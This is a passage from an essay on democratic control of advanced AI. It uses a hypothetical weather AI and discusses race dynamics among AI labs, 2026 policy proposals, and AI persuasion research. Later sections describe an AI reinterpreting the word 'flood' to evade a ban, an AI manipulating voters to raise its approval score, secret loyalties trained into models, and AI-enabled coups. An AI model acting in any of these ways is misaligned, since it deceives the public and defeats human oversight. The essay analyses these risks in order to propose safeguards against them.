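A higher voting threshold, like Weitzman's 75%, makes sense for steps that nobody can reverse. When doing nothing is the greater danger, the threshold should apply to inaction instead, as it does under Weitzman's rule, so that a minority can't let the glacier melt by blocking every plan.

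### A long reflection

Some philosophers propose a long reflection, a period in which humanity protects itself from catastrophe but puts off any final choice about its future until people have thought much more carefully. This could take generations. People would postpone only the choices that rule out other futures, such as which values to build permanently into a superintelligence. Cancer drugs and better flood warnings needn't wait, so the argument that delay leads to deaths applies mainly to a pause in AI development itself.

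The hope is that reflection would eventually lead people to agree, or at least to make fewer mistakes, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that it would bring agreement. If there are objective moral truths, they may seem so strange that people refuse to act on them. If there aren't, people who start from different values have little reason to reach the same conclusions, however long they think. Telling people what they would believe after a million years of thought might not persuade them either. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

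Waiting could also make compromise harder. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people who want ordinary comforts now might accept a bargain that gave them those comforts and left most other resources to others. Once they were very rich, they might want as many resources as they could get. But an early bargain would bind people who weren't there to negotiate it. One compromise would be to set a minimum share for every group early and leave the rest undecided.

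A long reflection would be useful even without full agreement, because it would give people time to find factual errors and bargains they had missed. The harder problem is preventing anyone from making a final choice in the meantime. A world government strong enough to stop every company and country could declare the reflection over and impose its own answer. Dividing the job among several independent bodies would be safer, if any of them could block an irreversible step but none could take one alone. They would also need fixed dates for reconsidering what they had blocked, since endless vetoes could also determine the future.

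## Can a collective decision bind those who run the AI, and resist steering by it?

Suppose the region decides in a fair vote that the weather AI may add a little rain but must never flood the valley. The company that runs the AI might ignore the decision. The AI might act too quickly for anyone to enforce the limit. Or the AI, or the people who control it, might have persuaded the residents to want what it was already going to do.

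### Two games that look alike

A company that ignores a public decision to slow down will usually blame its rivals, who would overtake it if it obeyed. Häggström's comparison of AI companies to players in a prisoners' dilemma supports this excuse, because in that game each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Landemore and Tang think the comparison is wrong, and argue in their essay on a global assembly to set the pace of AI that rival labs and states face a stag hunt, a game named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A party of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but each could leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal. Every hunter would rather share the stag, but one who expects the others to leave will take the hare.

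The tables give payoffs for two labs, with A's first. This is a prisoners' dilemma:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

And this is a stag hunt:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The only difference between the tables is that the 3s and 4s are swapped. In the first table, A does better by racing, whatever B does. In the second, A does best by copying B, so its choice depends on how much it trusts B to slow down. If A thinks B will slow down with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 4*p* from slowing down and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing. Slowing down is better only if *p* is more than two-thirds.

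Trust is harder to maintain in a larger group. Suppose there are six labs, and a single defector is enough to make a joint slowdown fail. If a lab thinks each of its five rivals has an independent 90% chance of slowing down, it sees only a 59% chance that all of them will, so it races. It would need to put each rival's chance at about 92% before slowing down itself.

Inspecting rivals can help a lot. If inspectors would detect cheating early, a lab that had slowed down could catch up, and betrayal might hurt it much less. If its payoff when betrayed rose from 0 to 1.5, it would need only a one-third chance that the others would cooperate, so 59% would be more than enough.

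### What would tell the two games apart?

Public statements are poor evidence that a lab would voluntarily slow down. When Amodei called in September for slower progress, Altman agreed within hours and Musk wrote "Dario is right". But in both tables each lab gains when the other one slows down, so a lab that intended to cheat would also call for a slowdown. Support for a binding law doesn't show this either, since players in a prisoners' dilemma also prefer an enforced truce to a race.

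Better evidence would come from what a lab does when it knows that a rival has slowed down and nobody will punish it for racing. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin. Anthropic has put off training its next model until January. If competitors who believe these delays are real respond by delaying too, that suggests a stag hunt. If they use the time to get ahead, that suggests a prisoners' dilemma. Even this evidence can be ambiguous. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them in 1972 but secretly expanded its programme. The expansion fits a prisoners' dilemma, but it also fits a stag hunt in which the Soviets believed the Americans were cheating.

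The game also depends on what each player believes about the danger. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4, a successful lead is worth 5, and a lead that ends in catastrophe is worth nothing. If the chance of catastrophe is *q*, racing ahead is worth 5(1 − *q*), which is less than 4 only when *q* is above 20%. Amodei's range of 10 to 25% spans that threshold, so it includes both the prisoners' dilemma and the stag hunt. An executive who put the risk at 2% would be in a prisoners' dilemma even if every competitor was in a stag hunt, and one such executive could be enough to prevent a shared slowdown.

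Different decisions about the same technology can be different games too. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* gives the example of nuclear weapons. If a country gives up 1 unit to build them and can then take 2 from an unarmed opponent, each side does better by building, whatever the other does. Deciding whether to use them against an opponent who can retaliate is closer to a stag hunt. Labs might likewise be strongly tempted to train a better model but not at all tempted to release one they expected to escape.

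Landemore and Tang describe a race among American labs inside a larger race between the United States and China. The fear that China will win is the main argument against binding rules at home, so ending the race between the countries would remove the best excuse for the race among the labs. They want assurance instead of coercion, and assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators who are brought in by the labs and apply the labs' own risk thresholds can't reassure a rival government.

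They are right about the evaluators, but they may be too quick to dismiss coercion. If a law took more than 2 units from any lab that raced, slowing down would be each lab's best choice in both tables, whatever the others did, so lawmakers wouldn't need to know which table applied. An assembly could make such a law more legitimate, but enforcing it would still depend on technical inspectors to find a hidden data centre.

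### What follows a breach?

Governments and companies have produced plenty of proposals since September 2026, but few of them contain any penalty.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the agreement closest to the American labs. President Trump and six AI companies signed it in September, and it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

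Nine countries, including France, Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call of 9 November, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta are not listed. Developers promise to build ways of shutting their models down, even during training, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments recognise a need for clear liability when harm crosses a border. The text names no penalty for breaking these promises. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports a complaint by the French safety group CeSIA that the Call lacked teeth.

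On 23 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked member states to develop within a year a worldwide framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that AI companies must be held accountable, as companies are in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy. His proposal would include the most people, but states haven't yet agreed on what it would require.

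Amodei's proposed legislation has more force. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control of the industry's overall pace. The government could block both a model's release and a training run inside a company, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Amodei's reason, which Rousseau's hunters would share, is that one company's defection can endanger everyone. But he rejects stopping altogether as infeasible and undesirable.

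The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go much further. The magazine *Reason* reported in November that it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. The bill would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

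| Instrument | Who decides | Who is bound | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The president and six companies | Those companies, voluntarily | No legal penalty |
| Paris Call | Nine governments and nine companies | The signatories, by promise | Nothing specified |
| Guterres's framework | UN member states | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |
| Amodei's proposed law | Congress, then regulators | Companies building the most advanced AI in the US | The government could block training or release |
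| OpenAI's capability limits | Labs, by agreement | The labs that agree | Nothing specified |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Congress | Developers under US law | They would be breaking the law |

Only the two legislative proposals would let an elected body overrule a company that refused to cooperate, and neither is law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs whom Stanton interviewed, expects them to try to regulate AI and Trump to veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. There seems to be enough public demand, since Austin cites a poll in which 57% of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation.

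American law also can't bind a Chinese lab. Amodei relies on export controls and better security to keep China behind while American companies slow down, and on safety talks with China. The two countries have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline provides modest assurance, but it could give each government some early evidence about the other's behaviour.

A company bound by a collective decision may still be unable to ensure that its AI complies. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". The weather AI's owners could sincerely promise to obey the region's vote without knowing whether the AI would follow it. A penalty would at least give them a reason to find out first.

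### When the AI is faster than the voters

Congress can take several years to act. In that time, Amodei writes, AI can go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country full of geniuses. The difference in speed is even greater for single actions, which the weather AI might take every second.

One possible answer is a standing mandate like those given to central banks. Britain's government sets an inflation target of 2%, and the Bank of England decides how to meet it. If inflation is more than one percentage point away from the target, the governor has to explain why in a public letter. The region could likewise vote on a range for rainfall and let the AI choose each day's weather. If rainfall left that range, control could pass automatically to engineers.

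People might be unable to assess a superintelligence's explanations, and the comparison has two other weaknesses. A change in interest rates takes many months to have its full effect, which leaves time to reverse it, but rain can flood a house the same evening. And inflation is a single number, while a mandate to be fair to the valley would need a good deal of interpretation.

Some limits can work at machine speed. American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the main share index drops 7% in a day, and close until the next day if it drops 20%. People chose these numbers beforehand, and the exchanges' own computers apply them. This works because trades go through the exchange and because a pause does little harm. At a dam, freezing the gates in the middle of a storm could be the worst choice, so the region would also have to decide what should happen when the AI reaches its limit,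 such as setting the gates to a safe position and calling the engineers. The company that profits from the AI shouldn't be the only one able to shut it off.

The simplest limits are outright prohibitions. In Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres insists that humans alone must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It is much easier to check whether an AI has access to the launch system than whether it is using that access wisely.

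Emergency powers are the other precedent, and they have a poor record of ending on time. A 1973 American law generally requires a president who sends forces into hostilities without approval from Congress to withdraw them after 60 days. In 2011, when the bombing of Libya passed that limit, Barack Obama's administration continued it, arguing that the operation didn't count as "hostilities". The emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 lapses each year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed it every year since. For the region, an extension should therefore need the approval of someone other than the person who holds the power.

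Lawyers found the gap in the Libyan case, and AI may be far better than they are at finding others. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to write, interpret and enforce law as well as be subject to it, and so to shape the rules that govern them. If the weather AI also decided what "flood" meant, it could put the valley under water without breaking the ban on flooding it.

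*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* would also have assemblies review the AI's decisions afterwards. Such review can reveal patterns and correct a mandate that isn't working, but it is a poor way to find rare disasters. If one in 1,000 of the AI's decisions breaks the rules, inspectors who check 3,000 at random have a 95% chance of finding a violation. If one in 10,000 does, checking 1,000 gives them less than a 10% chance. Another AI could check every decision, but only if it was independent of the first and didn't share its mistakes. The limits on irreversible harm have to work in advance, because no later review can restore a drowned village.

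### Buying time for people to decide

People could slow AI development instead of speeding up government. Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days in which companies may not use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models as an experiment and may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

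Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this absurdly short. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and understood Amodei to be proposing to slow to 50. He now thinks 85 would have been fairer, and he wants the car to stop. He supposes, optimistically, that once AI starts to improve itself, it would need six more generations to reach the most dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, less than a quarter of the year Guterres gave governments to design a framework. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days.

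The longer period would be comparable to the time a treaty or an assembly needs. But a delay is useful only if someone uses it to make a decision. If governments let those 540 days pass without deciding anything, as they have most of 2026, the region would get the same weather AI a year and a half later.

### How far can AI move an opinion?

Even a decision made in time and binding on everyone could be worth little if the AI had produced the opinions behind it. Two large studies published in December 2025 measured how well AI can change people's political views through conversation.

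In *Science*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported three experiments in which 76,977 people in Britain talked with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The researchers compared their opinions with those of people the models hadn't tried to persuade. Combining the most persuasive methods moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among people who had disagreed at the start. In a follow-up to one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later.

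The researchers also found that training a model specifically for persuasion made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Adapting the message to the individual added less than one point. Packing the conversation with factual claims worked best, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the most persuasive version, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

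In a study published in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with an AI model that supported one of the two leading candidates in a real election. Two months before the 2024 American election, in an experiment with about 2,300 participants, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was roughly four times the effect of campaign advertisements in earlier studies. A model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections, the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

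A shift of that size could change a close vote. Suppose 52% of the region opposes a plan to flood farmland in the valley and 48% supports it. If the weather AI talks with half the opponents and changes the votes of one in ten of those it talks with, 2.6% of all voters switch and the plan passes with 50.6%. If only 40% of the effect lasts until the vote, the plan fails with about 49%. An operator who wanted the plan to pass would therefore start the conversations shortly before polling day.

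Real campaigns differ from these experiments, in which participants had agreed to talk with an AI, paid attention to it, and heard nobody argue the opposite case at the same time. Many voters would close the chat window. But the models date from 2024 and 2025, and a superintelligence would probably be much more persuasive.

AI can also influence people without arguing with them. In 2023 Germain Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment on nearly 5,000 American users of the social network X, which they published in *Nature* in 2026. For seven weeks, some users saw a feed selected by an algorithm and others saw posts in chronological order. Switching the algorithm on made people about five percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans considered important. Switching it off had no comparable effect in the other direction, apparently because people kept following the accounts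 it had shown them. So even if the region switched off an AI that had been steering opinion, the AI's effect on people's opinions might persist.

### When the winner made the votes

In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) imagines a European country in 2029 where an AI with hidden backers detects public anxiety about immigration. It drafts a law for mass deportation, organises the signatures for a referendum, and fills online forums with supportive posts from invented mothers, soldiers and factory workers. The law passes with 58% of the vote. Real citizens cast every ballot, and the electoral system worked as designed. Altman asks whether this would be a triumph of direct democracy or a catastrophic failure.

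A vote can authorise a company to set the weather because the permission comes from people other than the company. If the company's AI created the majority by steering voters, the company has in effect given itself permission. The ballots would still be evidence of what people wanted that day, but they would no longer be a check on the company.

Not all influence spoils a vote. Politicians, newspapers and neighbours all try to change people's minds, and democracy would be pointless if nobody could. If the AI correctly tells the valley's residents that the clay under the dam is weak, those who change their votes as a result give a better mandate than they would have before. The difference between persuasion and manipulation must lie in how the AI changes people's minds.

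One useful test of a method of persuasion is whether it would work just as well for a false claim. If it would, it gives people no protection. Showing people a survey of the clay passes this test, because they can check the survey and it wouldn't persuade them if the clay were sound. In the *Science* study, the models relied on facts and evidence instead of psychological tricks, but people can't check twenty claims in a conversation of about ten minutes, and the models became more persuasive as they became less accurate. Even an accurate AI could mislead people by mentioning only the facts that favour its owner.

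The region could also test whether people would keep their new opinion after learning who had persuaded them, how, and what the other side says. Before a major decision took effect, it could invite 1,000 randomly chosen voters, show them the AI's messages and who paid for them, let opponents reply, and ask the voters to vote again. A drop in support from 58% to 56% would be within the usual margin of error of about 3 points, but a drop to 45% would be a good reason to repeat the referendum. The organisers would have to keep the AI away from the second vote, or the result would again reflect its influence.

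Rules on campaigning could prevent some of the damage. In the last 28 days before a British referendum, ministers and government departments may not publish material about the question. A similar rule could stop the weather AI and its owner from campaigning about their own mandate, though the ban should probably start earlier and cover ordinary conversations. Enforcing it would be hard if most residents got their news from the same company's chatbot, because refusing to discuss the referendum would leave them without information, and any answer would include some facts and omit others. It would be better to give both sides equally capable assistants, and to publish how those assistants answer common questions, than to trust one supposedly neutral AI.

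The AI might learn to steer people even if nobody asked it to. If the region judged it by public approval, it could raise its score by providing better weather or by persuading people to like the weather they had, and persuasion might well be easier. So the people who measure approval should not rely on the AI for their data, and they should compare approval with things that are harder to change by persuasion, such as the number of flooded houses.

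### Taking power without followers

All these safeguards work only if somebody can still enforce the law. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power outright. The group might be a company's executives, military officers or an elected government that wanted to end elections.

Until now, anyone who wanted to take over a country has needed many people to help. Soldiers had to occupy buildings, officials had to process orders and engineers had to keep the electricity on, and any of them could refuse. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. If a plot needs 20 units to obey and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing, all 20 will obey only about 12% of the time. If copies of one AI do the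 work, they will probably all obey or all refuse, so the plotters need to control only one system.

Davidson and colleagues identify three sources of danger. The first is that leaders could replace people who might refuse orders with AI that is personally loyal to them. The second is that somebody could train a secret loyalty into an AI that appears to serve everyone. An army might adopt such a system and test it for years without finding anything wrong until the AI acted on that loyalty. The third is that a few people inside a company or a government could have exclusive use of AI far stronger than anyone else's, and use it to plan, develop weapons or break into their opponents' computers.

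They recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, check it for secret loyalties, and prevent any individual from using the strongest models without oversight. They also want several institutions to have access to powerful AI so that no single group gains a decisive advantage. Governments should write the same protections into their contracts, especially for military systems. These measures would support the other safeguards in the region, because a company that can defeat the police has no reason to care about fines.

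An AI that refuses illegal orders could become the region's best means of enforcement, since it would disobey its own operators if they told it to flood the valley. But it would have to judge which orders were legal, and in a real constitutional crisis both sides claim to be the lawful government. If it guessed wrong, it could block the elected one. It would be safer to design it to help neither side use force until a court or legislature had settled the dispute. It would still have to keep the dams and hospitals running, because shutting down could kill people and give plotters another threat to make.

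Sharing access is also risky, because the more groups have a powerful AI, the more likely one of them is to misuse it or lose control of it. A reasonable compromise would be to let several independent bodies inspect the strongest systems and see the instructions they receive, while only a few groups could run them. The inspectors would also need the power to stop a system. They would need to start before the AI became powerful enough to defeat them, since people who already controlled such a system would have little reason to let inspectors in.
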